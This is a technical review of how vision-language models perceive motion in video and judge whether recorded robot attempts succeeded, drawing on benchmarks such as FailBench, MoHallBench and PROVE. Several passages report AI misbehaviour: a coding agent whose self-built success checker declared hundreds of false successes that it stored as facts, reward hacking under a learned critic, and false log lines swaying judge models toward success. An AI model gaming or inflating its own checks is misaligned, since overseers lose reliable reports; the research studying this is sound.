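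### What sampling can hide

Engineers call this effect aliasing. The spindle seems to move between frames by

apparent turn = (turns per second ÷ frames per second) − the nearest whole number

In frames taken one second apart, a marked spindle turning at 0.9 turns a second appears to creep backwards by a tenth of a turn per frame, and at 1.1 turns a second it appears to creep forwards. A viewer can read the direction reliably only if the spindle makes less than half a turn between frames, so one frame a second is enough only below 30 turns a minute. At exactly one turn a second, the spindle appears still. The mark moves 12 degrees during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second and might leave a slight blur, but in a small compressed picture this looks much like poor focus. An extra frame taken 0.3 seconds after one of the regular frames is a better remedy, because the mark will have moved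 108 degrees.

Slow movement has the opposite problem. Suppose a frame 768 pixels wide covers 60 centimetres of bench, and the vision encoder divides it into patches 16 pixels wide. A part creeping one millimetre a second moves about 1.3 pixels between frames taken a second apart, and takes over twelve seconds to cross one patch. The encoder's output for a patch depends on all its pixels, so even a shift this small can affect it, but perhaps no more than camera noise does. In frames a minute apart the movement would be obvious, because the part would have crossed nearly five patches. No single frame interval suits both this part and the spindle, which needs frames close together.

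Frames can also go missing after the camera has captured them. *PhysicalRealismBench-U*, a physics test published by the AI company Reka in 2026, includes a probe that put a random number on each frame of 120-frame videos and asked models to read the numbers back. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 72% of them and Qwen3.5-plus none, although both read every number when they received the frames as separate images. When the numbers ran in order, Gemini's score on the video rose to 100%, so it was evidently filling in numbers it hadn't read. A model monitoring a turning shaft would miss a brief stop if it filled in the motion the same way.

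### Where a movement gets lost

A model may get motion wrong because the frames don't show it, as with the spindle. If they do, the error can still arise in the encoder, or in a language model that answers based on what usually happens. To locate the error, a tester can show people the same frames the model received and train a linear probe on the model's activations.

In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced a simple movement through several models. In their basic videos, a single shape moves left, right, up or down, and the model picks the direction from four options listed in random order. LLaVA-Video-7B, an open model, was right 27.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 53.5% of the time. But a probe recovered the direction with 99.8% accuracy from the output of LLaVA-Video's encoder, and with about 95% from the position where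 the language model computes its answer.

The first of those probe results may overstate what the encoder represents, because a probe with access to all the frames could compute the motion itself by subtracting an early position from a late one. This objection applies less to the second result, because the network has combined the frames by then. Expectations about how objects usually move can't explain the failure, because a yellow circle has no usual direction. The model apparently encoded the information but didn't connect it to the words in the options. In REVEAL's probes on reversed footage, however, the signal faded inside the language model, so where the failure occurs may depend on the kind of motion.

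Lee and colleagues estimate that at most 0.91% of the examples in a large set of video instructions depend on direction. After training on 100,000 synthetic videos, LLaVA-Video-7B got 99.7% right on new videos of the same simple kind but did worse with photographed objects on natural backgrounds. They then also trained it to predict the shape's displacement from the difference between neighbouring frames. The resulting model averaged 85.9% accuracy across simple and more complex synthetic scenes, compared with 25.9% for the original model.

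Results on ordinary footage are better. In *MarineLife-16K* (2026), a collection of marine videos with questions, closed models averaged 95.8% on the motion of objects and open models about 88%. Camera movement was harder. On one measure, Claude Opus scored 60.0% and Grok-4.3 scored 53.3%, in line with the near-guessing scores in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. The high scores for objects rule out a general inability to report motion. But because fish are usually swimming, they don't show how a model would do on still subjects.

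### A still picture taken for motion

The opposite error is to report motion where nothing moves. *PixFoundation 2.0* (Siam, 2025) tested for it by repeating a single frame for the length of a clip, which is also what a frozen camera feed sends. The models saw the repeated frame beside the real video on a split screen and had to outline an object from a description such as "the elephant walking to the left". Another model had chosen the frame that seemed to fit the description best. The correct outline covers only the elephant in the real video.

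A second test reversed the motion. GPT-4o rewrote each description to fit the video played backwards, so "to the left" became "to the right". The split screen showed the backward and forward versions together. After Siam removed the ambiguous cases, 152 descriptions from 28 videos remained. The scores below, out of 100, average how well the outlined area and its edge match the correct ones.

| Model | Real video alone | With a still beside it | Reversed video alone | With the forward video beside it |
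|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.5 | 22.8 | 36.8 | 21.9 |
| VideoGLAMM | 48.2 | 21.6 | 53.9 | 34.0 |
| RGA | 56.1 | 28.2 | 60.3 | 37.0 |
| Sa2VA | 58.9 | 28.5 | 61.1 | 37.0 |
| Molmo 2.0 with SAM 2.0 | 70.0 | 40.5 | 63.1 | 33.1 |

Several scores fell by about half when a still image was placed beside the video. That is roughly the drop expected from a model that did not use motion at all, since outlining the right animal perfectly on both sides of the screen would score 50 instead of 100 for area. When a blank picture replaced the still, Sa2VA lost only 4.1 points and VideoGLAMM 0.3, so the split screen itself had little effect.

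When the clip contained only the repeated still, the correct response was to outline nothing, but VideoGLAMM, RGA and Sa2VA outlined 67–69% of the area of the object that the description seemed to fit. These percentages measure area, so they don't show how many clips each model got wrong.

People also use "walking" for an elephant in a photograph, so a model that outlines the elephant may not be claiming that it moves. Some other descriptions, such as "the parked vehicle", fit a still image perfectly. Siam removed 148 descriptions of that kind from the 793, and Sa2VA's score still fell from 60.6 to 30.5. Removing them doesn't resolve the ambiguity of "walking", which a test for a pump should avoid by having the model say directly whether anything moves during the clip.

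Siam also built a system that identifies the object from one well-chosen frame and then follows it through the video. It scored 57.4 on the real videos, close to Sa2VA's score. A system can therefore score well on the ordinary version of this task with hardly any perception of motion.

### Small changes between two frames

Users often care less about motion than about whether a task has advanced. *SpatialLogic-Bench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave models a task, such as packing goods or ironing, and two frames from a recording of a robot doing it. The model had to pick the frame closer to completion. The researchers kept every tenth frame of the recordings and made 28,250 pairs, with the frames in each pair five to twelve or more of these ten-frame steps apart.

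Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the second frame would be right half the time. People scored 97.3% at the smallest gap and 100% at the largest.

| Model | Gap of 5 | Gap of 8 | Gap of 11 | Gap of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 75.0 | 89.7 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 77.4 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.1 | 57.3 | 56.0 | 56.5 |

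The averages don't show that the models are strongly biased toward the second frame. GPT-4o was right for 99.8% of pairs in filmed order and 53.7% in reversed order. It did use the pictures, because otherwise it would have picked the second frame just as often in reversed order and got almost every reversed pair wrong. InternVL-8B almost ignored them. At the largest gap, it was right for 86.2% of pairs in filmed order and 15.8% in reversed order, so it picked the second frame about 85% of the time in either order.

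In a live camera feed, the newest frame always comes last, so a model with this preference would report progress even on a job that is going backwards, such as a part slipping out of its slot. A test that used only recordings of successful work, shown in the order they were filmed, would not reveal the bias.

The researchers also gave models a written account of what had changed between the frames. At the largest gap, GPT-4o's accuracy on reversed pairs rose from 58.3% to 95.2%, while InternVL-8B's rose only from 15.8% to 21.5%. GPT-4o's main difficulty seems to have been perceiving the change. But a sentence such as "the arm has released the apple" nearly gives away the answer, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o reasons about harder tasks.

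### Reporting the action that usually happens

Expectation is easiest to measure with human actions, because labelled videos show what people usually do with each object. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses counts of how often each action occurs with each object to find expected actions that a clip doesn't contain. The benchmark has 11,306 clips, averaging about eight seconds, and 40,493 questions. It covers three kinds of motion hallucination, in which a model reports a human movement that the video doesn't show.

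Co-occurrence hallucination starts from an object, a room or a neighbouring action, as when a model reports that someone opened a refrigerator because there is a refrigerator in the picture. The team calculated which verbs to expect from Charades, a collection of videos of household activities:

P(v | o) = N(o, v) / Σ N(o, v′)

PMI(o, v) = log [P(v | o) / P(v)]

N(o, v) is the number of times verb v occurs with object o, and the sum runs over all verbs for that object. The data contain 306 openings of a refrigerator and 237 closings, so P(open | refrigerator) is 306/543, or 0.56. The second quantity, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares this with how common the verb is overall. The PMI for opening a refrigerator is 2.23, so opening is about nine times as common with refrigerators as in general. A verb counts as expected if it has a high P and a positive PMI, which excludes verbs such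 as "hold" that go with nearly everything. The test then asks about an expected verb in a clip where nobody performs that action.

In sequential inference hallucination, a model sees the beginning of an action and reports an ending it was not shown. To test for this, the team used videos of 11 sports with predictable endings, such as a diver entering the water or an athlete releasing a javelin, and removed all frames from the ending onwards. In similarity hallucination, a model confuses related actions. Some questions pair actions with a similar purpose, such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation and the Heimlich manoeuvre, and others pair two stretches of the same video, only one of which contains the action.

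Models answer yes-or-no questions about all three kinds of clip. For co-occurrence and similarity, they also answer multiple-choice questions with "None of these" as one of the four options. For the shortened sports clips, they also write a free description. The table gives yes-or-no results for the ten open models tested, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both the clip with the action and the clip without it, so guessing gives 25%. The published formula suggests a different pairing, but the raw scores fit only this one. The last column gives the share of free descriptions that include the missing ending.

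| Model | Object | Room | Neighbouring action | Missing ending | Similar purpose | Similar picture | Ending invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 27.9 | 50.1 | 19.9 | 5.5 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 66.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 19.3 | 37.9 | 19.1 | 6.9 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 36.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 18.4 | 34.3 | 15.1 | 6.8 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 54.0 |
| Molmo-2-8B | 28.9 | 49.9 | 24.4 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 24.4 | 43.3 |
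| Perception-LM-8B | 36.8 | 63.1 | 34.8 | 22.3 | 38.1 | 34.5 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3 | 26.3 | 14.3 | 11.0 | 20.7 | 22.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 18.6 | 32.2 | 15.5 | 7.1 | 16.4 | 17.4 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.1 | 53.6 | 25.7 | 11.5 | 39.3 | 36.2 | 57.0 |
| Tarsier2-7B | 24.5 | 48.5 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 27.6 | 31.7 | 5.7 |
| VideoLlama3-7B | 24.7 | 47.1 | 25.0 | 18.1 | 22.7 | 23.6 | 52.4 |

Many scores were below chance because the models usually reported the action for both clips. Multiple-choice scores were much higher, between 48% and 88%, but the bias toward the expected action remained. When Qwen3-VL-8B received the clip without the action, it chose the action from the other clip 78.6% of the time and "None of these" 20.4% of the time.

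Tarsier2 invented the ending in only 5.7% of its descriptions, but when the question named the ending, it answered "yes" for 52.3% of the shortened clips. Naming the event in the question seems to lead the model to report it, which is a reason to ask a monitor for a description before asking whether a particular event has happened.

The team also tested Qwen3-VL-8B by cutting dive videos short at different points. With the first 10% of the dive visible, 80.4% of the model's answers correctly stated that the diver had not entered the water. Accuracy fell to 27.6% at 30% of the dive, 5.9% at 50%, and 0.5% at 70%, when the diver was still in the air. If this carries over to machines, a model would be least likely to detect a failure near the end of a cycle, when everything so far has gone as usual. However, video of a stalled machine continues and shows it standing still, whereas the shortened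 dive videos end.

The model also made more errors when the verb was more strongly expected. It correctly rejected absent actions 57.3% of the time for the verbs least associated with an object and 22.9% of the time for the most associated. Among verbs with a high P, however, it rejected those with a high PMI more often (67.3%) than those with a medium or low one (21.9% and 30.3%). Chen and colleagues suggest that a model needs less visual confirmation for everyday actions such as picking something up. They tested only human movement, deliberately chose difficult cases and left out the large closed models, so their error rates don't apply to machine monitoring in general.

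### Why "Has it stopped?" belongs in the test

Suppose a tester shows a model 100 clips of a running pump and 100 of a stopped one, and asks "Is it moving?" each time. The model answers "yes" for 90 of the running-pump clips and 60 of the stopped-pump clips. It is therefore right on 90% of the running clips and 40% of the stopped ones, and its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 65%.

That figure combines two things, how well the model distinguishes motion from stillness and how readily it says "yes". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates them. It assumes that each clip produces some amount of evidence for motion, with random variation, and that the model says "yes" above a certain threshold. The sensitivity d′ measures how far apart the two groups of clips lie:

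d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A model that can't tell the clips apart has a d′ of zero, however often it answers "yes". With a d′ of 1.03 and no bias, this model would answer "yes" to about 70 moving and 30 still clips, and its balanced accuracy would be 0.70. A better threshold would therefore raise balanced accuracy by only five points, and most of the remaining errors occur because the model is poor at telling moving clips from still ones.

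From the calculation alone, the bias could be towards the word "yes" or towards reporting motion. Asking "Has it stopped?" about the same clips distinguishes the two, as these invented figures show.

| "Yes" answers | 100 moving clips | 100 still clips |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it moving?" | 90 | 60 |
| "Has it stopped?", if the model favours the word "yes" | 60 | 90 |
| "Has it stopped?", if the model favours reporting motion | 10 | 40 |

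If a model is biased towards the word "yes", it answers "yes" to both questions for at least 50 of the still clips, and a user who asks both can catch the contradiction. A model biased towards reporting motion answers consistently but is wrong about the same 60 still clips each time, so asking again doesn't reveal the error. If the clip never shows the pump running, "Is it standing still?" is a fairer second question, because "stopped" implies earlier movement.

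Both patterns occur in Chen and colleagues' results. They asked "Does the video show…?" and "Does the video show no one…?" about each action. For sports clips without the ending, MiniCPM-V-4.5 answered "yes" to the first question 99.4% of the time and to the second 96.8% of the time. InternVL3-8B answered "yes" to the first for 99.2% of these clips and "no" to the second for 89.6%. These answers are consistent with each other but wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" to nearly every question of the second form, whatever the clip. The clumsy wording may explain this better than motion does, so a tester should use plain sentences for both questions.

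Adding frames doesn't remove the bias. When the number of frames per clip increased from 2 to 128, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 31.9% to 76.4% on household actions that happened, but fell from 73.8% to 43.9% on expected actions that didn't happen. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 with 2 frames to 0.62 with 8, then fell to 0.60 with 128. Beyond 8 frames, the main effect of adding more was to make the model more likely to report the action.

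### Naming the object and the moment

A yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck even when the tester asks both questions. Reka therefore gives credit only if the model also identifies the object and the range of frames. The benchmark has 1,300 computer-made videos of 120 frames each. In 1,200 of them, paired videos show the same scene with and without a violation of physics, such as an object that vanishes, hovers, passes through another or starts moving without a cause. In the other 100, an object passes behind something and reappears normally, so any violation the model reports is a false alarm. Each relevant object is labelled with a number, and each frame shows a counter. A program compares the model's answer with the known violation.

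Requiring the model to name the object and the frame range makes a lucky answer unlikely. In a scene with four objects and twelve ten-frame stretches, a model that said "yes" and guessed the rest would name the right object and stretch one time in 48. A matching object number and frame range are hard to produce without using the video, whereas a model can make up an explanation in words after choosing its answer. A model monitoring a pump could likewise report that the shaft has been still since 4:00, rather than that something has stopped.

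GPT-5.5, with the frames sent individually, had the best F1 under this rule, 60.1%. The lowest score was about 14%. The April 2026 edition had 550 videos, and its best F1 was 39.5%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro (Reka, 2026). The videos and models changed between editions, so the difference doesn't measure progress. The wrong answers are often plausible accounts of normal events. In one video, an object vanishes at frame 40, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that it moved to the edge and left the picture.

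When Reka supplied the objects' positions in each frame as text, Claude Opus 4.8's F1 for objects that start moving without a cause rose by 141%. The model could evidently judge the physics once it had the positions, but had trouble getting them from the pixels. Reka also varied how long an object stayed in one place before jumping to another and then vanishing. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the jump in 12 of 108 versions, all with a long stay in the first place and a short one in the second. A pump that stalls a second or two before the user asks would show a similar pattern.

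### Comparison with frame differencing

A tester should compare any model's score on "Is it moving?" with that of a much simpler method. Frame differencing subtracts the brightness of each pixel in one frame from that of the same pixel in the next, and reports motion if enough pixels change:

share changed = pixels with |new brightness − old brightness| > threshold, divided by all pixels in the region

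For the pump, the region would be a small box around the shaft. With a fixed camera and steady light, this program could well exceed the balanced accuracy of 0.65 in the example. Its output doesn't depend on the user's wording or on how the task usually goes.

The program fails in predictable ways. If the threshold is 8 brightness levels and a passing cloud darkens the room by 10, every pixel changes and the program reports motion in a stopped pump. A camera that adjusts its own exposure has the same effect. If someone bumps the bench and the picture shifts by a pixel, the pixels along the edges of every object change. A hand passing in front of the shaft also counts as motion, because the program doesn't identify what moved. A second box on a part of the wall that should never change helps with lighting and exposure changes, because a change in both boxes suggests that the light or the camera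 caused it. The program also reports stillness for the spindle that turns once per frame, and for a slow-moving part with little contrast unless it compares frames further apart.

Frame differencing can also help find the source of a model's errors. If it separates the moving clips from the still ones under steady conditions, using exactly the frames the model received, then those frames captured the motion, and a slow frame rate doesn't explain the model's wrong answers. If it fails, and people looking at the same frames can't tell the clips apart either, the tester should change the camera or the frame interval before trying another model.

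## Judging recorded robot attempts

Judging a finished attempt should be easier than monitoring a live feed, because the recording is complete and the answer doesn't depend on when the user asks. The model receives an instruction, such as "push the tube onto the pump's outlet", and a video of a robot arm trying to follow it, and must judge whether the robot succeeded.

### What depends on the verdict

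A single robot-learning experiment can produce thousands of attempts, more than people can review, so research teams increasingly use a vision-language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded. They use its judgments as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a robot to repeat the behaviour that led to success. They also use them to train new policies (the networks controlling the robot) only on successful recordings, and to rank policies by success rate. A robot can also try again when the model judges that an attempt failed.

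The damage from a false success depends on how the verdict is used. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that it ends one attempt too early if the verdict controls a retry, that it inflates a published score if the verdict ranks policies, and that training can amplify the error if the verdict is a reward. In one case they describe, a coding agent built its own success checker and calibrated it on sixteen attempts. The checker later declared 699 successes, 91% of which were false. The agent had stored those verdicts as facts, and its run scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

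Training on a learned reward can also increase a type of failure that the success rate doesn't show. In *CriticHack* (2026), Li and colleagues trained a policy on scores from Robometer, a model that rates robot videos. Task success rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object rose by about 11. Training on the simulator's own success signal also raised task success, but without a significant rise in wrong-object failures.

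People judge robot attempts more credibly, but they can't judge enough of them. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods of checking robot behaviour and found that verdicts become less credible as they become easier to produce and more frequent.

### Staged failures and the traces they leave

Early work showed how much a judge's accuracy depends on where the recordings come from. Li and colleagues describe SuccessVQA, a 2023 system that reached about 90% balanced accuracy on videos of a robot inserting gears, filmed from a new camera angle. It reached 62% on unfamiliar first-person videos of people.

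Researchers then wanted systems to explain failures as well as detect them. *REFLECT* (2023) turned a robot's sensor record into a layered written summary and had a language model use it to explain what went wrong, so that a planner could correct the error. *AHA* (2024) trained a vision-language model to detect and explain failures, using simulated failures that a program called FailGen made by altering successful attempts. The paper acknowledges that the model's explanations stay close to the kinds of failure in its training data. *Guardian* (2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model equalled or beat GPT-4o at detecting execution failures in three collections of real recordings that were not used to train it.

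Staging failures is easier than collecting natural ones, but it can leave artifacts in the data. Suppose a program creates "failed" videos by playing successful placements backwards, or by pairing an unaltered video with a different instruction. A model can then learn to recognise backward motion, or an instruction that names an object the robot never touches. It will do well on any test made by the same program, even if it cannot tell a fitted tube from a loose one. Failures in ordinary operation are often less obvious. For example, a peg may stop just short of its hole, or a gripper may close beside the part.

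### Fourteen sources and thirteen judges

FailBench, published in September 2026, tests whether judges work beyond the recordings they were developed on. Navasardyan and colleagues screened about 30 public collections and kept 14, 12 of real robots and two simulated. They drew 2,197 attempts from these, including 1,176 failures. All the robots are arms with simple two-jawed grippers working at a tabletop.

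The team groups the failures by origin. Organic failures happened by themselves while a policy or a person controlled the arm. Planned failures are deliberate mistakes. Synthetic failures were created after filming, for example by editing a successful trajectory. By the published counts for each source, 848 of the failures are organic, 168 planned and 100 synthetic, and 60 come from a source that doesn't document how it assigned its labels.

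The labels come from the original collections. In RH20T, the operator who recorded an attempt graded its quality, and in RoboArena the evaluator at the laboratory recorded the outcome. The simulators applied their own success rules, which can also be wrong. Li and colleagues cite an audit of seven simulation benchmarks in which one rule counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. For BotFails, Navasardyan and colleagues counted an episode as failed if any frame carried an anomaly label, so a robot that made a mistake and recovered would still count as a failure. They inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced attempts with wrong or ambiguous labels. They also left out several intermediate grades, such as near-completion, which a judge in practical use would have to handle.

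Each judge received the instruction and the video, or 32 evenly spaced frames if it couldn't take video. Two sources supply only start and end frames. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged with equal weight over 13 of the 14 sources. The average excludes the REFLECT recordings, which contain only failures and so have no balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Trained for | Average of 13 sources | Contact-rich assembly |
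|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general use | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | general use | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | general use | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | general use | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | general use | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | failure detection | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | failure detection | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | robot tasks | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | failure detection | 0.59 | 0.50 |
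| HY-Embodied-0.5 | robot tasks | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | general use | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | failure detection | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | failure detection | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The best judge was wrong about one attempt in four. Scores seem to depend somewhat on how the failures arose. Averaged by source, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.74 on organic failures, 0.79 on planned ones and 0.83 on synthetic ones. But the planned and synthetic averages each come from only two sources, and its scores on the organic sources range from 0.60 to 0.89.

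The specialists did worse than most of the general models, and all five averaged lower scores than the models they were built from. RoboReward-8B scored 0.62 and ViFailback-8B 0.59, against 0.68 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the starting model for both. Guardian and FailSense scored less than half a point below their starting models, which is practically a tie. Guardian came that close only because it clearly beat its starting model on the two sources released with it. On the other eleven sources, it scored 0.60 and its starting model 0.64. The two sources released with Guardian are also the only ones limited to start and end frames, so Guardian may have adapted to that format as much as to the failures.

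RoboFAC-7B shows how a published score can mislead. It labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes from its own source as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53. Its developers had reported 80.6% plain accuracy on a collection of 960 failures and 244 successes. With the same two rates, a model would score

(960/1204) × 1.00 + (244/1204) × 0.067 = 0.811

on that collection, almost exactly the published figure. Answering "failure" every time would score 0.797.

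Navasardyan and colleagues also reproduced Guardian's published results closely on its two home sources, so their test procedure probably doesn't explain the low scores. However, *Guardian* reports 0.86 accuracy on execution failures in RoboFail, REFLECT's collection, while in FailBench the model recognised only 9 of the 30 real-robot failures from that collection. The recordings may have been prepared differently for the two tests.

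### Why contact is harder to judge than motion

Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89 on PhAIL, one of the FailBench sources, in which a robot moves items from one bin to another. Of the 67 failures, 61 were timeouts. An item that hasn't reached the second bin is easy to notice because it covers many pixels and stays in the wrong place for many frames.

In the assembly recordings, a person steers a robot arm to fit parts onto a task board and remove them. The outcome can depend on a few dozen pixels, such as those showing whether a peg is fully inserted, and the gripper may cover them. Models that could detect that an object had moved from one bin to another did little better than chance on these recordings. No model scored above 0.60 in the main comparison, though Gemma-4-31B reached between 0.61 and 0.65 in later runs with cropped or masked pictures. With 124 attempts, a score near 0.60 has a standard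 error of about 0.04.

Navasardyan and colleagues suggest that the models may also have scored low because they lack knowledge of this particular task board. They didn't label every failure as one of motion or contact, so their explanation rests on the examples they examined.

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a controlled experiment in which a simulated arm has to release a cube inside a tray. In each failed attempt, the gripper still held the cube at the end, and only the cube's height varied. Qwen3.8-27B judged the final frame from a low front camera. When the cube was above the tray's two-centimetre rim, the model accepted none of 160 failures as successes. When the cube hung one to one and a half centimetres above the tray floor, where the rim could hide the gap beneath it, the model accepted 148 of 160.

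*PROVE* (2026) compared an automatic evaluator with 6,500 human verdicts on robot attempts at 65 actions and found 206 errors, so the evaluator was right about 97% of the time. Of the errors, 157 came from five actions: switching on a kettle or a microwave, and closing a fridge, a dishwasher or a blender lid. A door open by a few millimetres looks closed in the last frame, and an appliance that came on briefly and went off again can look as if it had started properly. Even an accurate evaluator's errors can therefore come mostly from misjudging contact and brief events.

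Four of the FailBench sources also recorded force or sound, which might settle some of these cases, but none of the judges received those signals.

### A leaning towards success

Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the written reasoning that Gemma-4-31B produced before its answers. The model often identified the doubtful point and then reported success anyway. For a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, its reasoning included the question of whether the toy was inside, but no answer. In another recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, which stayed empty, but the model reported that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. It also judged a bolt to be inserted when the robot had only brought it to the hole and turned it halfway. Three cameras filmed another attempt, in which the gripper never closed on some grapes. The grapes appeared to be between the jaws from one angle,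 and the model relied on that view although the other two showed them on the table.

The evidence in the paper is weaker than the abstract suggests when it calls this a systematic bias. All the traces come from one model. The team followed no fixed protocol, read only a small share of the errors, and says that nothing in this part of the analysis is statistically supported.

The team found that the model's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, so the errors don't come from the model reasoning only briefly on hard cases. More reasoning may still help, because difficult recordings probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, and the model might have done even worse on them with less.

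Other work gives better counts of these errors. *PROVE*'s evaluator wrongly accepted 160 failures and wrongly rejected 46 successes. The survey by Li and colleagues includes one judge whose errors were all false successes and another that passed 61 of 101 failed runs. But not every model leans toward accepting failures. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B labeled almost every attempt a failure. A reduced version of *PROVE*'s evaluator, given neither the initial scene nor a picture of the goal, rejected 402 successes and accepted 170 failures. Which way a model errs evidently depends on its training and the evidence it is given.

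Changing the prompt can reduce one type of error while increasing the other, as moving the threshold would in signal detection theory. In an experiment that Li and colleagues describe, a judge with a generic prompt passed 26.1% of failures in a pick-and-place task. After the researchers optimised the prompt on three demonstrations, the judge passed no failures but recognised only 68.8% of successes.

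Text accompanying a video can push a model's verdict towards success, much as a false claim from a user does. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) describes a robot that had to pass a pen from its left arm to its right and put it on a plate, but the right arm never took the pen. Given only the frames, a Qwen model correctly answered that the attempt was losing progress. Given a log line falsely reporting the handover and placement, the same model answered that the robot was making progress, and cited the log. Li and colleagues report that such lines turned correct verdicts into wrong ones 10 to 35 percentage points more often than neutral lines did, for Gemini, Qwen and GPT models. A one-line warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect.

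Some newer models also seem to make little use of evidence they report. Guan and colleagues asked each judge separately whether the gripper was still holding the cube, which means failure in these tasks, and used a regression to estimate how strongly the answer was related to the judge's verdict. A reported grasp should make acceptance less likely, so the weight should be negative. For an ideal judge it would be −0.86 for stacking cubes and −0.57 for placing one in a tray. GPT-6 Astra's weights were −0.02 and −0.05, so its answer about the grasp had almost no relation to its verdict. Claude Fable 5.1's were also close to zero, while Claude Opus 5.5's were −0.32 and −1.47. Each judge had only one frame and used a low reasoning setting, and the regression can't show what caused a verdict.

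### Cropping to the region that decides the outcome

Cropping the pictures might help if the deciding evidence is small. Navasardyan and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Flash. They first gave the model the instruction and four frames from the attempt, and it returned one rectangle around the region that would settle the outcome. The model wasn't told the outcome, so the rectangle couldn't reveal it. Software then cropped the pictures from fixed cameras to that rectangle and left those from wrist-mounted and other moving cameras whole. Finally, the model judged the attempt with the same prompt and number of frames as before.

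Cropping raised the average from 0.773 to 0.797. It corrected 223 verdicts and introduced 160 errors, a net gain of 63 across 2,166 attempts. Chance alone would rarely produce so large an imbalance (p = 0.0015). The score rose 10.7 points on SimplerEnv, one of the simulated sources, and 7.0 on RoboArena, where the workspace is wide and the important object is small. It fell 4.5 points on PhAIL. The assembly score rose only from 0.567 to 0.591.

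Cropping seems to help by removing distractions. In a further experiment, the team kept Gemini's rectangles but used Gemma-4-31B as the judge. It averaged 0.768 on full pictures, 0.787 on cropped ones and 0.784 when the software blacked out everything outside the rectangle, which removes distractions without adding detail. Enlarging the crop to the size of the original picture gave only 0.774. A closer camera would add detail, but the team didn't test one.

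The team also combined the three strongest judges by majority vote. The vote scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single model in that comparison, and cost about three times as much. On assembly it scored 0.55. The vote is correct only when at least two of the three models are, which limited the gain even though the models often err on different attempts.

Asking one model several times is a simple way to reduce random variation in its verdicts. *World-Gymnast* (2026) takes the majority of five verdicts for each attempt. But a model that consistently mistakes a hanging cube for a released one will do so in all five.

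A second camera view can supply evidence that cropping and voting cannot. Guan and colleagues trained a simple policy on the attempts that Qwen3-VL-8B accepted. In the tray task with the low front camera, the policy succeeded 75.6% of the time. When accepted attempts also had to pass a check from a second camera, the rate rose to 94.0%. A stricter threshold without the extra view worked less well. In a stacking task, it lowered the success rate from 91.4% to 72.8% because it discarded too many good attempts.

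### When failures are rare

FailBench contains roughly equal numbers of successes and failures, but a robot in regular use may fail rarely. Suppose 5% of 1,000 attempts fail, and a judge correctly labels 77% of failures and 77% of successes. It would flag about 38 of the 50 failures, but also about 218 of the 950 successes, so only about 15% of the attempts it flags would be failures.

The same judge can be useful for one purpose and bad for another, as these calculated figures for 1,000 attempts show.

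| Attempts that fail | Alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Attempts passed | Share of passed attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 257 | 15% | 743 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 500 | 77% | 500 | 23% |
| 95% | 743 | 98% | 257 | 85% |

Using the judge to filter recordings of a good robot lowers the share of failures from 5% to 1.5% but discards nearly a quarter of the successes. The judge is much worse as a reward for a robot that has barely begun to learn, because 85% of the attempts it rewards are failures.

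Different pairs of rates can also give the same balanced accuracy. A judge that leans towards success might catch 64% of failures and pass 90% of successes, which again averages 0.77. In 1,000 attempts with 5% failures, it would raise about 127 alarms, 25% of them real, but it would miss 18 failures instead of 12.

Ranking policies brings a different problem. If a policy's true success rate is p, a judge with both rates at 0.77 reports

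reported success = 0.77 × p + 0.23 × (1 − p) = 0.23 + 0.54 × p

A policy that succeeds 95% of the time appears to succeed 74% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time appears to succeed 55% of the time. The better policy still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 35 percentage points to 19, so a team needs more trials to detect it.

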